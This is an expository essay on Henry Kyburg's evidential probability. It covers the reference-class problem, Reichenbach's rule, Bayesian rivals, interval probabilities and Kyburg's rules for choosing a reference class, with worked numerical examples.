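# Kyburg's theory of probability: reference classes, statistical inference and the reliability of methods

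## Frequencies, single cases and the reference-class problem

Henry E. Kyburg Jr. (1928–2007) was an American philosopher who taught philosophy and computer science at the University of Rochester. His theory bases every probability on knowledge of how often something happens in some class of cases. A probability belongs to a statement, such as "Tom will be alive a year from now", and depends on a body of knowledge, the set of statements a person accepts. Two people who accept the same statements should arrive at the same probability, whatever they feel about the matter. The probability is usually an interval, such as "between .4 and .6", because people seldom know a frequency exactly. Kyburg at first called this epistemological probability and later evidential probability. Its main rival throughout his career was the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief.

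Kyburg's theory addresses a problem about single cases. Kyburg (1993), in *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning*, gives the example of Tom, a miner and a Baptist. The survival rate for a given year is .917 among all miners and .950 among Baptist miners. Both figures are correct and Tom belongs to both groups, but the probability that he survives the year cannot be both .917 and .950. He also belongs to many other groups (men, people of his exact age, residents of his county, people with his blood pressure), each with its own survival rate. These rates describe groups, while Tom himself will either live or die, and the rates alone don't determine which group to judge him by. Choosing that group is the reference-class problem.

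The reference class is the class whose frequency someone uses to assess a particular case, and the target property is the one whose frequency is at issue, here surviving the year. The notation %(T, R) = [p, q] means that the proportion of Rs that are Ts is between p and q. When the rate is known exactly, p and q are equal, so the miners' record is written %(survives, miner) = [.917, .917].

### Direct and inverse inference

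The step from a group's record to a probability for one member goes by the name of direct inference. As a schema it has two premises and a conclusion:

> c is an R.
> %(T, R) = [p, q].
> So the probability that c is a T is [p, q].

The schema cannot be deductively valid, since Tom's case would then yield two incompatible conclusions from true premises. Paul Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* therefore treats the premises as a reason for the conclusion, but one that further information can defeat. For example, someone who knows only that a coin is fair can put the probability that its next ten tosses all land heads at 1/1024. After learning that the first nine landed heads, they still know that the coin is fair, but the probability of ten heads is now 1/2.

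Inverse inference goes from an observed sample to the make-up of the population. Kyburg illustrates the contrast with direct inference using an old example in *The Basic Bayesian Blunder*. Concluding that Socrates is mortal because all men are mortal is direct inference, while concluding that all men are mortal because Socrates, Plato and Churchill were is inverse inference. Statisticians long regarded direct inference as harmless and inverse inference as suspect, but direct inference seems to depend on inverse inference. Nobody has examined every miner, so the figure of .917 must have come from a sample.

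In the 1920s and 1930s R. A. Fisher, and Jerzy Neyman with Egon Pearson, argued that statistics could do without inverse inference. Bayesian statisticians and philosophers later brought it back. Kyburg did not fully side with either camp. He had argued since 1959 that direct inference "is all we need", though it is more complicated than people had thought, and much of the complication lies in choosing the reference class.

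### Reichenbach's rule

The standard advice, from Hans Reichenbach's *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, is to use "the narrowest reference class for which we have reliable statistics". For Tom, that class is Baptist miners, which gives .950. The advice is sensible because the rate among Baptist miners already reflects their being miners, while the rate among all miners doesn't reflect that Tom is a Baptist.

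For Reichenbach, a probability is the limit that a relative frequency approaches in a sequence of events, so a single event such as Tom's survival does not really have one. When people attach a number to a single event, they transfer to it, by what he called a "fictitious" extension of meaning, a number that belongs to the sequence. This is useful because a person who always bets that a die will not show six will be right in five throws out of six, so it is good policy to treat each throw as though it had a 5/6 probability of not being a six. Reichenbach called a statement adopted in this spirit a posit, and the number attached to it its weight. The bets need not all be of one kind, because a lifetime of small unrelated predictions, each favouring the more probable event, also forms a sequence in which the policy succeeds more often than not.

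Reichenbach's rule depends on its requirement that the statistics be reliable. The narrowest class that contains Tom is the class whose only member is Tom. The survival rate in that class is either 0 or 1, and nobody can find out which until the year is over. A rule that favoured narrowness alone would therefore always select that class and never yield a usable number, as Thorn points out in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*. Reichenbach's requirement prevents this, but he offered no measure of how reliable the statistics have to be. He supposed that a physician, asked about a patient's chance of dying, will know which class to use. Kyburg wanted a rule that would settle the matter without the physician's judgment, and his use of intervals lets him compare a narrow class about which little is known with a broad class about which much is known.

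A harder case arises when neither class contains the other. Thorn's example is Robert, who lives in a south-facing apartment on the third floor. The rate of car ownership is .6 among residents of south-facing apartments and .4 among third-floor residents, but it is unknown among residents of south-facing apartments on the third floor. Kyburg and Teng (2001), in *Evidential Probability*, a chapter of *Uncertain Inference*, quote Reichenbach's admission that "the calculus of probability cannot help in such a case". Rates in a class A and in a class C do not determine the rate among things that are both A and C. On Reichenbach's view, the best a logician can do is recommend gathering more data.

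A small example shows that he was right about the arithmetic. Suppose ten people live in south-facing apartments and six of them own cars, while ten people live on the third floor and four of them own cars. Four people belong to both groups. If all four own cars, then two of the other six south-facing residents do, and none of the other six third-floor residents do. If none of the four owns a car, then all of the other six south-facing residents do, and so do four of the other six third-floor residents. The same two rates are therefore compatible with a rate of either 0 or 1 in the overlap.

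Reichenbach's admission does not rule out a conclusion about Robert, because it concerns a frequency, the unknown rate among south-facing third-floor residents. The question about Robert concerns a probability given what is known, and one may have grounds for assigning that probability without knowing the rate in the overlap. Thorn thinks it reasonable to conclude that the probability lies in the interval [.4, .6] if the rates among south-facing residents and among third-floor residents are the only relevant information, and he credits Kyburg and Teng with the same idea.

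In his later paper, Thorn derives a single number. He considers all pairs of one south-facing resident and one third-floor resident, and keeps only those in which both people own cars or neither does. The pair of Robert with himself is one of these. Both people own cars in .6 × .4 = .24 of all the original pairs, and neither does in .4 × .6 = .24, so both own cars in half of the pairs that remain. Thorn argues that this class of pairs is more specific than either of the original classes, and that its rate of .5 should therefore override theirs.

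Half is a natural answer for evenly balanced evidence. The method is less convincing when the two rates agree. If both were .6, the same calculation would give .36 / (.36 + .16), or about .69, which is higher than either. Thorn counts this in the method's favour, since two pieces of evidence for ownership ought to reinforce each other. But whether a rate of .6 is evidence for ownership depends on the rate in the whole building. If .9 of all residents own cars, each of the two facts about Robert makes ownership less likely, and the two together should give a figure below .6. (If the two facts are independent of each other among owners, and also among non-owners, the answer is .2.) Thorn's result therefore depends on more than the two rates, which gives some support to Reichenbach's caution.

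### Credences, priors and two urns

The Bayesian approach starts from credence, a person's degree of belief, which it usually represents by one number between 0 and 1. Kyburg introduces the approach with an example on which, so far as he knew, everyone agrees. Urn 1 holds one white ball and one black, and urn 2 holds one white and two black. Someone picks an urn, with an equal chance of picking either, and then draws a ball from it, with an equal chance of drawing each. If the ball is black, what is the probability that it came from urn 1?

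Before the draw the probability of urn 1 is 1/2. This is its prior probability. The probability of picking urn 1 and then drawing black is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and for urn 2 it is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. A black ball therefore has a probability of 1/4 + 1/3 = 7/12 in all, and urn 1 accounts for 1/4 of that 7/12, which is 3/7. This is the posterior probability of urn 1, and urn 2 gets the remaining 4/7. The step from 1/2 to 3/7 is an instance of conditionalization, the rule that the new probability of a hypothesis H on learning E is the old probability of H given E. Bayes' theorem is the formula that computes it:

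P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E).

People who disagree about what probability is will read the 3/7 differently. A frequentist will say that in 1,200 repetitions of the experiment, about 700 draws will be black and about 300 of those will come from urn 1. A Bayesian who takes probabilities to be personal opinions will say that anyone with a credence of 1/2 in each urn must move to 3/7 on seeing black, or be incoherent. On the frequency reading, the step to 3/7 is still direct inference, because the reference class has narrowed from all the trials to those that gave a black ball, and 3/7 of those used urn 1. It is not inverse inference "proper", as Kyburg uses the phrase, because the prior of 1/2 was itself a known frequency.

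The calculation can also be done without an exact prior. Suppose one knows only that each urn has at least a .2 chance of being picked. Applying Bayes' theorem to every prior that meets this condition gives a set of posteriors for urn 1, ranging from 3/19 (about .16) to 3/4. Fisher did not think this legitimate; he allowed Bayes' theorem only where the prior is known exactly. Kyburg thought it a natural extension, though he noted that someone who works with a set of distributions is no longer a Bayesian in the classical sense.

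The dispute begins when the prior is not based on a known frequency. A coin of unknown make has landed heads 60 times in 100, and someone wants the probability that its long-run rate of heads is above a half. Calculating this with Bayes' theorem requires a prior distribution over the possible rates, but nobody has drawn this coin from a collection of coins with known rates. The Bayesian uses the person's credences before the tosses as the prior. Kyburg would not accept credences that lack a basis in frequencies as premises for statistics, and much of his theory is an attempt to reach conclusions about populations without such credences.

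### Does every account of probability have the problem?

Alan Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the reference-class problem arises for Bayesians as well as for those who identify probability with frequency. He claims that each of the main accounts of probability faces a dilemma. Versions informative enough to guide belief and action face a form of the problem, while versions that escape it are so uninformative that it is unclear why anyone should be guided by their probabilities. He calls the latter "no-theory" theories.

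On the logical account, a probability measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis, as a matter of logic. "Tom is a miner" and "Tom is a Baptist miner" support the hypothesis that Tom will survive to different degrees, so somebody has to decide which evidence counts. Rudolf Carnap, who did most to develop the account, answered that all of it does. This settles the choice of evidence, but the degree of support still depends on the language used to describe the evidence and on the numerical parameters built into the measure. Kyburg observes that personal judgement enters at both points.

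On the propensity account, a probability is a physical tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. But any event results from many set-ups at once. Tom's coming year is a year in a miner's life, and also a year in the life of a Baptist miner in a particular mine with a particular roof, and the tendency may differ for each description. One can reply that the only true set-up is the complete state of the world at the time. This removes the choice of set-up, but we cannot repeat that state to find out its tendency.

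The subjective account is the hardest to show to have a reference-class problem. If a person's credences need only obey the laws of probability, then reference classes play no role, and a credence of .1 that Tom survives is as permissible as one of .95. Most subjectivists want to add that a person who knows a chance should match it. David Lewis named the usual form of this requirement the Principal Principle. In the version that Kyburg discusses, the credence that a is F, given that a is G and that the chance of a G being F is r, should be r. He calls the principle "essentially vacuous" as it stands, because nobody ever knows only those two things. Once the person's other knowledge is included, the principle needs a proviso that none of it is relevant, and saying what makes something relevant amounts to solving the reference-class problem.

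The strict subjectivist has a good reply, that coherence alone gives more guidance than this. Bruno de Finetti showed that two people who start with different credences will come closer together as they condition on more and more of the same observations, provided that neither starts from an extreme opinion and both regard the observations as exchangeable. Observations are exchangeable for a person who thinks their order irrelevant, so that the probability of any run of successes and failures depends only on how many there are of each. But this result does not seem to provide guidance without a reference class. A person who regards Tom's survival as exchangeable with that of other miners treats him as one more miner, and a person who regards it as exchangeable only with the survival of Baptist miners has chosen another class. The choice of class is now part of the prior, and if two people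 group the cases differently, the theorem does not guarantee that they will ever agree about Tom.

The prior is also large. Kyburg cites a calculation by the philosopher Gilbert Harman that a person needs about a billion probabilities in advance to be ready to conditionalize on any combination of thirty pieces of evidence.

So Hájek's argument holds up rather well against its most resistant target. It is less clear how it helps the frequency theorist, who still has no solution even if other theorists share the problem. Hájek proposes taking conditional probability as basic. There is a probability of survival given that one is a miner and another given that one is a Baptist miner, but no further fact about Tom's probability apart from such conditions. He concedes that this leaves open which condition to use in practice. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023),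 a contribution to a debate about individual predictions, similarly argues that calling the probability a credence does not settle which objective considerations ought to fix it. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* finds that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for those who predict many individual cases together, but cannot solve it for one individual.

Thorn argues that writers who call the reference-class problem decisive against objective single-case probabilities typically just describe the problem, and that Hájek's doubts about direct inference depend on peculiarities of Reichenbach's version. His objection seems fair. Because there are many classes with different rates, some rule for choosing among them is needed, but one can only judge whether there is a good rule by examining the candidates.

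### Kyburg's aim and main works

Kyburg and Teng hold that probabilities should reflect frequencies in the world, and that the probability of a specific event should depend on everything known about that event. Reichenbach had wanted both. Kyburg, unlike him, treated the probability of a single case as a genuine probability, defined for a statement relative to a body of knowledge, and tried to specify exactly which facts in that body of knowledge make one reference class the right one.

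Kyburg developed his theory over several decades. He first stated it in full in *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief* (1961), after discussing the frequency, personal and logical theories. He reworked the system in *The Logical Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1974). In *The Reference Class* (1983), he wrote that the 1974 system had technical faults and, worse, that in working through an example it was hard to be sure one had found the right class. The article proposes repairs and a more orderly procedure for choosing a class. A collection of his essays, *Epistemology and Inference*, came out the same year. His 2001 book with his former student Choh Man Teng contains the late form of the theory. In *The Basic Bayesian Blunder*, Kyburg remarks that it is not easy to state a principle of direct inference that leads to no difficulties, "though I think that after some 25 years,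 I've gotten close to it".

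## How Kyburg defines the probability of a statement

Kyburg's definition connects a statement S with a body of knowledge K. Relative to K, the probability of S is the interval [p, q] if there are terms x, y and z, standing for an individual, a reference class and a target property, that meet four conditions:

> (a) K contains "S if and only if x is a z".
> (b) K contains "x is a y".
> (c) K contains "%(z, y) = [p, q]", which means that the proportion of ys that are zs is between p and q.
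> (d) x is a random member of y with respect to z, relative to K.

K also has to meet some minimal requirements, for example that it doesn't contain both a statement and its denial.

In *Rational Belief*, Kyburg (1983) gives the example of John, who will draw a chip from an urn and go to the movies tonight if and only if the chip is black. Suppose we know only that between 60% and 70% of the chips are black. Here S is "John will go to the movies tonight", x is the chip that John will draw, y is the class of chips in the urn, and z is the property of being black. If the chip is a random member of the chips in the urn, the probability that John goes is [.6, .7].

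Now suppose the person learns that some chips are round and some square, that John always picks a round one on purpose, and that between 15% and 20% of the round chips are black. The chip is no longer a random member of all the chips with respect to being black, because the person knows of a smaller class that contains it and has a different frequency of black chips. It is a random member of the round chips, so the probability that John goes falls to [.15, .20]. The probability changes because K has changed, although the urn and John's habits are the same as before.

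The frequency statement in (c) is a general claim about chips or coin tosses, not a record of observed counts. As Kyburg notes in *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge*, a person may have inferred it from a sample, found it in a handbook or heard it from a dependable colleague. Some such statement is always available, because even a person who knows nothing about a class knows that between 0% and 100% of its members have a given property. In the worst case, then, the probability of S is [0, 1].

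### Random members

Most of the difficulty is in (d). Statisticians usually treat randomness as a feature of a procedure, so a random sample is one drawn by a method that gives every possible sample the same chance. Mathematicians apply the word to sequences. Richard von Mises, who identified probability with limiting frequency, worked with infinite sequences of outcomes so irregular that no system for choosing places in advance would change the frequency. Kyburg (2002), in *Semantics for Interval Probabilities*, calls this "a nice bit of mathematics" but adds that nobody ever thought such sequences existed in nature, or that a 70-year-old man's probability of reaching 71 was a limit in one of them. He had already doubted that mathematical randomness was useful to statisticians in a 1972 comment on Alberto Coffa's history of the subject.

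Kyburg's own notion of randomness is a relation between an individual, a class, a property and a body of knowledge. Kyburg (1974) explains it with a well-balanced die in *Randomness*, a chapter of *The Logical Foundations of Statistical Inference*. Any toss of the die is "merely" another toss, unless we already know how it came out. Ordinarily, nothing else we can know about the toss would keep us from saying that the probability of a one is about 1/6.

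Being a random member in this sense neither requires random sampling nor follows from it. If a perfect lottery machine draws a chip and I see that it is white, the chip is not a random member of the chips with respect to being black. John's chip can be a random member even though I have no idea how he picks it, as long as nothing in K leads to a conflicting probability. If I knew that John badly wanted to see the film and was likely to peek, I would have grounds to deny that his chip was a random member. The relation also depends on the property. Once I know that John always takes a round chip, his chip is not a random member of the whole urn with respect to being black. It may still be one with respect to being scratched, if I don't know whether round chips have more scratches than square ones.

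A critic may object that ignorance of how John chooses is not the same as knowing that he is equally likely to choose any chip. Kyburg answers that he makes no such assumption. When we treat the next toss of a coin merely as a toss, and not as a toss that Jane performs on Tuesday, we disregard irrelevant knowledge without adding any new knowledge.

On Kyburg's account, a probability statement is true only if S is true in a proportion between p and q of the models in which (b) and (c) are true for the right reference class. A model, in the logician's sense, settles which objects the names in a language refer to and which objects have which properties. Suppose an urn holds three chips, two of them black, and c is one of the three. There are three ways to choose the two black chips, and c could be any of the three chips, which makes nine models. In six of them c is black, so the probability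 that c is black is 2/3.

This count gives the nine models equal weight. Carnap at first gave equal weight to every model of a language, which Kyburg says "didn't work." Kyburg's use of equal weights is much more modest, because every model he counts already contains the known frequency of black chips. But the count still treats c as if it could equally well be any of the three chips, which is a small assumption of symmetry between the members of the class. Not knowing how the chip was chosen leads to the same number as knowing that every chip had the same chance, and describing the first case as disregarding knowledge doesn't by itself explain why. Kyburg needs a further argument that people who reason this way will seldom go wrong.

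### Statements that share a truth value

Condition (a) lets a statement about a trip to the movies get its probability from a frequency among chips. It rests on the equivalence condition, under which two statements have the same probability for a person who knows that they have the same truth value. The statements need not mean the same thing, and neither event has to cause the other.

Kyburg gives the example of choosing ice cream. I know that I will choose chocolate if and only if the coin in my hand lands tails when I toss it. I also know that the coin is a 1979 quarter and that nobody will toss another such quarter first. I therefore know that three statements have the same truth value: that I will not choose chocolate, that my coin will land heads, and that the next 1979 quarter to be tossed will land heads. There may be no statistics on my taste in ice cream, but there are plenty on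 coins, so the probability that I will not choose chocolate is about 1/2.

Kyburg's *Objective Probabilities* (1989) uses the same idea to argue against the view that unique events call for subjective probabilities. Consider a newly minted coin that I will toss once and then melt down. The frequency of heads among tosses of that coin will be either 0 or 1, and nobody can gather data on it. But I know that this toss will land heads if and only if the next toss I perform lands heads, and the next toss I perform is a toss of a coin. Kyburg's *Probabilistic Acceptance* mentions that one could instead infer that the coin would land heads about half the time in a possible world where it was tossed often, and base the probability on that.

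Kyburg handles less artificial events in the same way, such as whether his friend Sam will be at home after supper. Anyone who has known Sam for a long time has some idea how often he goes to the movies on week-nights, even though the question seems a perfect case for subjective judgment. Sam likes Westerns and studies hard before chemistry examinations, but knowing that a Western is showing or that an examination is coming up is like knowing that quarters land heads a little more often than dimes. Kyburg warns against letting the variety of our knowledge about Sam "serve as an excuse for guessing wildly". If Sam decides by tossing a coin, his going out is as good a case for an exact probability as the toss.

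The connection has to be in K, though. If Sam obeys the coin on only 19 evenings out of 20, there is no biconditional to use. But if the coin lands heads half the time, the frequency with which he goes out on such evenings is still between .45 and .55.

Kyburg's hardest example is a plutonium plant in India with a unique design, where it is unclear how a melt-down could have an objective probability. He replies that the plant will melt down if and only if the cooling system fails or the rod control system fails, and that one can keep breaking these statements down until one reaches parts with known records, such as gate valves that fail about once in ten thousand hours. Engineers do roughly this, but the records of the parts don't determine how often they fail in combination. Suppose a main valve and its backup each fail in one year out of a hundred. They fail in the same year with a frequency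 of .0001 if the failures are independent, but the frequency could be anything from 0 to .01, and a single fire might disable both. Unless K contains grounds for independence, the probability of a melt-down will be a wide interval. I think that is the right answer for someone who lacks those grounds, but it is less impressive than "objective probabilities for unique events" might suggest.

The equivalence condition is also too permissive without some restriction. For any statement S, let n be 1 if S is true and 0 if S is false. Then S is true if and only if n equals 1. We know that n belongs to the set {0, 1}, and exactly half of the members of that set equal 1. So (a), (b) and (c) hold for every statement, with a frequency of 1/2.

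Kyburg therefore restricts the terms that can replace y and z. *Probabilistic Logics and Probabilistic Networks* (Haenni, Romeijn and colleagues, 2008) describes his language as having one specified set of predicates for building reference classes and another for building target properties. Leaving "member of {0, 1}" off the list blocks the trick, but someone has to decide which predicates to include.

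### What an interval means

Kyburg's *Knowledge and Uncertainty* explains the interval with a ticket that pays $1 if S is true. If the probability of S is [p, q], one should not sell the ticket for less than 100p cents or buy it for more than 100q cents. For John's trip to the movies, the limits are 60 and 70 cents. A Bayesian with a credence of .65 has a reason to buy at 64 cents and a reason to sell at 66. Kyburg's theory permits both trades but gives no reason to make either.

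Some other writers derive upper and lower probabilities from behavior. C. A. B. Smith looked at the odds a person would offer on an event and against it. Someone who refuses an even-money bet on a coin, and insists on at least 2 to 1 whichever side they back, has an interval of about [.33, .67] for heads. For Kyburg, known frequencies determine the interval, and a person's odds can be right or wrong by that standard. The interval is also not a set of equally good degrees of belief. On the reading of Haenni and colleagues, only the end-points are quantities. They are bounds, and the evidence doesn't support any particular degree of belief between them.

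Kyburg objected to single-number probabilities because they can imply much more information than the person has. Suppose that, on no evidence, I give a probability of .01 to the first ball drawn from some source being purple, and .02 to the second being purple if the first one is, and that I regard the order of the draws as irrelevant. These seemingly cautious opinions imply that my expected value is .01 for the long-run frequency of purple and .01 × .02 = .0002 for its square. The variance is then .0002 − .0001 = .0001, and the standard deviation is .01. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from the mean, I must be at least 99% sure, before seeing a single ball, that no more than 11% will be purple in the long run.

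A Bayesian can answer that .02 was a bad choice. Someone who is really ignorant should raise the probability of another purple ball far more after drawing one, and a value such as .5 for the second draw would leave room for populations that are mostly purple. This seems right, but the Bayesian then has to choose both numbers carefully to represent ignorance, and Kyburg can still ask what the choice is based on. With no knowledge of the frequency of purple balls, his own theory gives [0, 1], which commits me to nothing and doesn't help me price a ticket.

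### How intervals behave

If the probability of S is [p, q], the probability of its negation is [1 − q, 1 − p]. The probability that John stays away from the movies is [.3, .4], because if between 60% and 70% of the chips are black, then between 30% and 40% are not. The ticket prices are consistent with this, since selling a 60-cent ticket on his going has the same result as buying a 40-cent ticket on his staying away. Either way, I gain 60 cents if he stays away and lose 40 cents if he goes.

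When one statement follows from another, its lower probability is at least as high as the other's. "John will go out somewhere tonight" therefore has a lower probability of at least .6. When K contains exact frequencies, the intervals are single points and behave like ordinary probabilities. If an urn has four kinds of chip, in proportions 1/8, 1/4, 1/16 and 9/16, and all I know about a chip is that it comes from this urn, the probability that it is one of the first two kinds is 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8.

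In general, however, intervals do not add. Kyburg's example is a die that someone knows to favor the one at the expense of the two, or the reverse. Suppose the frequencies of ones and twos each lie between 1/12 and 1/4 and always add up to 1/3. The probability of a one is then [1/12, 1/4], as is the probability of a two. Adding the lower ends and the upper ends gives [1/6, 1/2], but the probability of "one or two" is exactly 1/3. A person who added the intervals might pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on a one or a two, which is worth only about 33 cents.

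The two intervals leave out the fact that the frequencies move in opposite directions. So one can't calculate the probability of a compound statement from the intervals of its parts, and has to use what K contains about the frequency of the compound. Kyburg proves something weaker than addition. If K contains the information that S and T are not both true, then there is a number in the interval for S and a number in the interval for T whose sum is in the interval for "S or T". For the die, 1/12 and 1/4 are two such numbers, as are 1/6 and 1/6.

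A more general theorem is that, for any finite set of statements, at least one function B obeys the ordinary laws of probability and gives every statement in the set a value inside its interval. In John's case, B might assign .65 to his going and .35 to his not going. The theorem applies to one body of knowledge at a time, since a function that fits now may no longer fit after conditionalizing on new evidence.

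Kyburg's price limits apply to each ticket separately, so someone could respect them while buying a ticket on John's going for 69 cents and selling an identical one for 61, and would lose 8 cents whatever John did. Prices that follow a single probability function never add up to a sure loss, and the theorem guarantees that, for any finite collection of tickets, some such prices respect all of Kyburg's limits. But not every choice of prices from the intervals is safe. For example, anyone who prices the one at 1/12 has to price the two at 1/4 to avoid a sure loss.

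Intervals can lose information even for a single statement. Suppose I know that a coin is biased 2 to 1, but not whether it favors heads or tails. The interval for heads is [1/3, 2/3], which includes 1/2, a value I know to be wrong. A set containing just 1/3 and 2/3 would be more accurate. Kyburg acknowledges the example, but he thinks intervals are something people can plausibly claim to know.

### Is the relation a matter of logic?

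Kyburg calls the relation between a statement, a body of knowledge and an interval "a purely objective, logical relation". His *Objective Probability* distinguishes this from the objectivity of frequencies, such as the proportion of black chips in an urn, which don't depend on what anybody knows. A probability depends on what is known but not on who knows it, just as what follows from a set of premises doesn't depend on who accepts them.

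Subjectivists can promise agreement between people only in the long run, and Kyburg notes a "less gratifying counterpart" to de Finetti's convergence theorem. For any number of trials, some starting opinions are so far apart that they will still differ intolerably after that many trials.

Isaac Levi, an American philosopher whose interpretation of probability Kyburg described as "quite close to mine", thought this conception of logic too strict. A person's confirmational commitment, in Levi's terms, is the rule that determines their credences for any set of full beliefs they might come to hold. In *Probability logic, logical probability, and inductive support*, Levi (2010) agrees with Carnap that credences should change according to such a rule. But Carnap hoped that logic would single out one rule for everybody, while Levi thinks that logic only determines which rules are coherent and that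 a person with a good reason may exchange one for another. Kyburg dropped Carnap's demand for exact numbers, but he still allowed only one state of belief for each body of knowledge.

Two engineers with identical records on gate valves might disagree about whether a valve of a new design is just another gate valve. Levi could regard both as reasonable until one gives the other a reason to change. For Kyburg, if they really accept the same statements, at most one of them is right.

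Kyburg can partly accommodate them. Most real disagreements involve people who don't accept quite the same statements, and the theory also lets people act differently at prices inside the interval. He could also challenge Levi to say what would be a good reason for changing the rule. Any evidence would belong in K and affect the probability anyway, and it is unclear why anything other than evidence should affect what anyone believes about the valve.

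I find that reply persuasive about the valve but less so about the rules. Kyburg changed his definition of randomness between 1974 and 1983, so the same K could give S one probability under the earlier rules and another under the later ones, with no new evidence. Kyburg could say that he was correcting a mistake, as logicians do without making validity subjective. But he also needed a list of admissible predicates, though he had criticized Carnap for letting probabilities depend on a choice of language. Once the language and the rules are fixed, the probability follows mechanically, and by the mid-1980s there was a working procedure for choosing the reference class in one kind of database. Levi's objection still raises the question of whether two sensible people could start with different rules.

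## Rules for choosing the reference class

Kyburg's definition is of little practical use until one can tell which class an individual is a random member of. Doing so requires a procedure that derives a single interval from a body of knowledge. Ronald Loui's *Computing Reference Classes* (1986) describes a first program, written at the University of Rochester, for carrying out Kyburg's rules.

### The procedure

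Loui's example is the next game of the New York Mets, a baseball team. Someone knows that the Mets will play at home, that Dwight Gooden will pitch and that Keith Hernandez will bat, and wants the probability that the Mets will win. This person may have records of home games, or of games in which Hernandez batted, but none of games that fit all three descriptions. The procedure has five steps:

1. Find every statement of the form "x is a T" that must have the same truth value as the statement in question, given what the person knows. "I win my bet" may be equivalent to "the next game is a Mets victory".
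2. List the classes to which the person knows that x belongs. These are the candidate reference classes.
3. For each candidate R, find the narrowest interval the person knows for %(T, R).
4. Compare the intervals. Two candidates conflict if neither interval contains the other. Keep a candidate only if it defeats every candidate with which it conflicts.
5. Of the candidates that remain, use the one with the narrowest interval. That interval is the probability.

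Under the specificity rule, the simplest of the rules, a class can defeat another class that contains it. Step 5 applies the strength rule, which selects the narrower interval when one interval lies inside another, even if the narrower interval belongs to the wider class.

Suppose the person knows nothing about home games with both players, so the interval for that class is [0, 1], but knows that the Mets win between 30% and 50% of their home games. Since [0, 1] contains [.3, .5], the classes don't conflict, and the probability is [.3, .5]. Now suppose the interval is [.1, .6] for home games with both players and [.4, .8] for home games. Neither interval contains the other, so the classes conflict, and the probability is [.1, .6] because home games with both players are a subset of home games. The probability isn't the overlap, [.4, .6], because the two intervals describe different classes.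 For example, the Mets could win 70% of their home games but only 20% of those in which both players appear.

When there are more than two candidate classes, the rules can select one of intermediate size. Suppose the intervals are [.45, .55] for all Mets games, [.5, .7] for home games and [.4, .9] for home games that Gooden pitches. The intervals for all games and home games conflict, and the specificity rule favors home games. The interval for Gooden's home games contains both of the others, so it conflicts with neither. Home games and Gooden's home games therefore survive step 4, and the strength rule selects the narrower interval, [.5, .7].

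The procedure always returns exactly one interval. At least one candidate survives step 4, because the interval [0, 1] is always available and conflicts with nothing. Two survivors can't conflict, since each would have to defeat the other, and two candidates can't defeat each other. The survivors' intervals are therefore nested, and one of them is the narrowest.

Reichenbach required reliable statistics for a reference class, and Kyburg compares intervals instead. A narrow class with poor data has a wide interval, and Kyburg treats the data as too poor to use when that interval contains the interval of another class. Haenni and colleagues call this rule, the strength rule, "controversial", and it also conflicts with conditionalization.

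### Three ways for one class to defeat another

Kyburg sets out three rules of defeat in *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge*. Specificity is the most familiar. For example, if someone knows that ball 18 is in a room where half of the balls are black, and also that it is in urn A, where 80% of the balls are black, the figure for the urn defeats the figure for the room.

The rule needs careful wording, because the same fact can be stated in many ways. The set whose only member is ball 18 contains a black ball if and only if ball 18 is black. This set belongs to the class of one-member sets of balls from the room, half of which contain a black ball, so that class is another candidate, with a frequency of .5. The balls in urn A are not part of it, because a ball is not a set of balls. Kyburg therefore lets urn A defeat any class that has a suitable part with urn A's frequency,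 which here is the class of one-member sets of balls from urn A.

A frequency known under one description doesn't always carry over to another. Someone may estimate the probability that the next ball drawn is black from the frequency of black among past draws. If 80% of the balls in urn A are black, that share is relevant only if draws from urn A also yield black 80% of the time, which might be false if people reach for the white balls.

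The Bayesian rule covers cases in which someone knows how the individual was selected. Suppose the room holds 100 balls in ten urns, and 50 of the balls are black. Nine urns hold four black balls and one white ball each, which accounts for 36 of the black balls. The tenth urn holds the other 55 balls, of which 14 are black. For a person who knows only that ball 18 is in the room, the probability that it is black is .5. Now suppose the person learns that someone picked an urn at random and then picked ball 18 at random from that urn. The frequency of black in trials of this kind is

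.9 × .8 + .1 × 14/55 ≈ .745.

The figures .5 and .745 conflict, but specificity cannot settle the matter, because a trial is not a ball. Kyburg's solution is to work with pairs. Take every pair made up of one trial and one ball in the room. The ball is black in half of these pairs. Some of the pairs match a trial with the very ball drawn in it, and in those the ball is black with a frequency of .745. The matching pairs are part of a class that has the same frequency as the room, so their frequency defeats the room's. (Kyburg pairs urns with balls instead, which doesn't quite work. There are only 100 pairs of an urn and a ball inside it, and the ball is black in exactly half of them.)

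Knowing the selection process makes an even larger difference to the reverse question of which urn a black ball came from. In 550 trials spread evenly over the urns, about 410 draws will be black, and only 14 of those, or about 3%, will come from the tenth urn. If someone had picked a ball directly from the whole room, the figure would be 14 out of 50, or 28%.

The rule helps only if the person knows how often each urn is picked. If someone first picks an urn by a method the person doesn't know, the frequency of black in such trials could be anywhere from about .25 to .8. That interval contains .5, so there is no conflict, and by the strength rule the probability is again .5.

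The larger-sample rule applies when the individual in question is itself a sample. Suppose someone has examined 10,000 members of a population and found that 5,000 of them are Bs. Whatever the true proportion of Bs is, at least 97.5% of samples of that size come within .04 of it. If this sample is a random member of the class of such samples, the probability is at least .975 that between 46% and 54% of the population are Bs. But the 5,000 Bs themselves form a smaller sample that the person has also examined, and the same reasoning applied to it would lead us to infer that nearly the whole population are Bs. Kyburg blocks this inference with the rule that a sample defeats any smaller sample that is part of it.

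The 5,000 Bs are a bad sample, as a statistician would say, because somebody selected them for being Bs, but the rule also covers smaller samples that nobody selected on purpose. If a coin lands heads 70 times in its first 100 tosses and 520 times in all 1,000, the larger record takes precedence. This rule favors the larger sample, whereas specificity favors the smaller class, but both keep people from ignoring something they know.

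Kyburg thought these rules are enough when every frequency is either known exactly or not known at all, because he had seen no example that seemed to need another rule. He also noted that specificity follows from the Bayesian rule. For example, the first ball is black in half of all pairs of balls in the room. The class of all pairs includes those in which a ball from urn A occurs twice, and the ball is black in 80% of those, so urn A defeats the room by the Bayesian rule as well.

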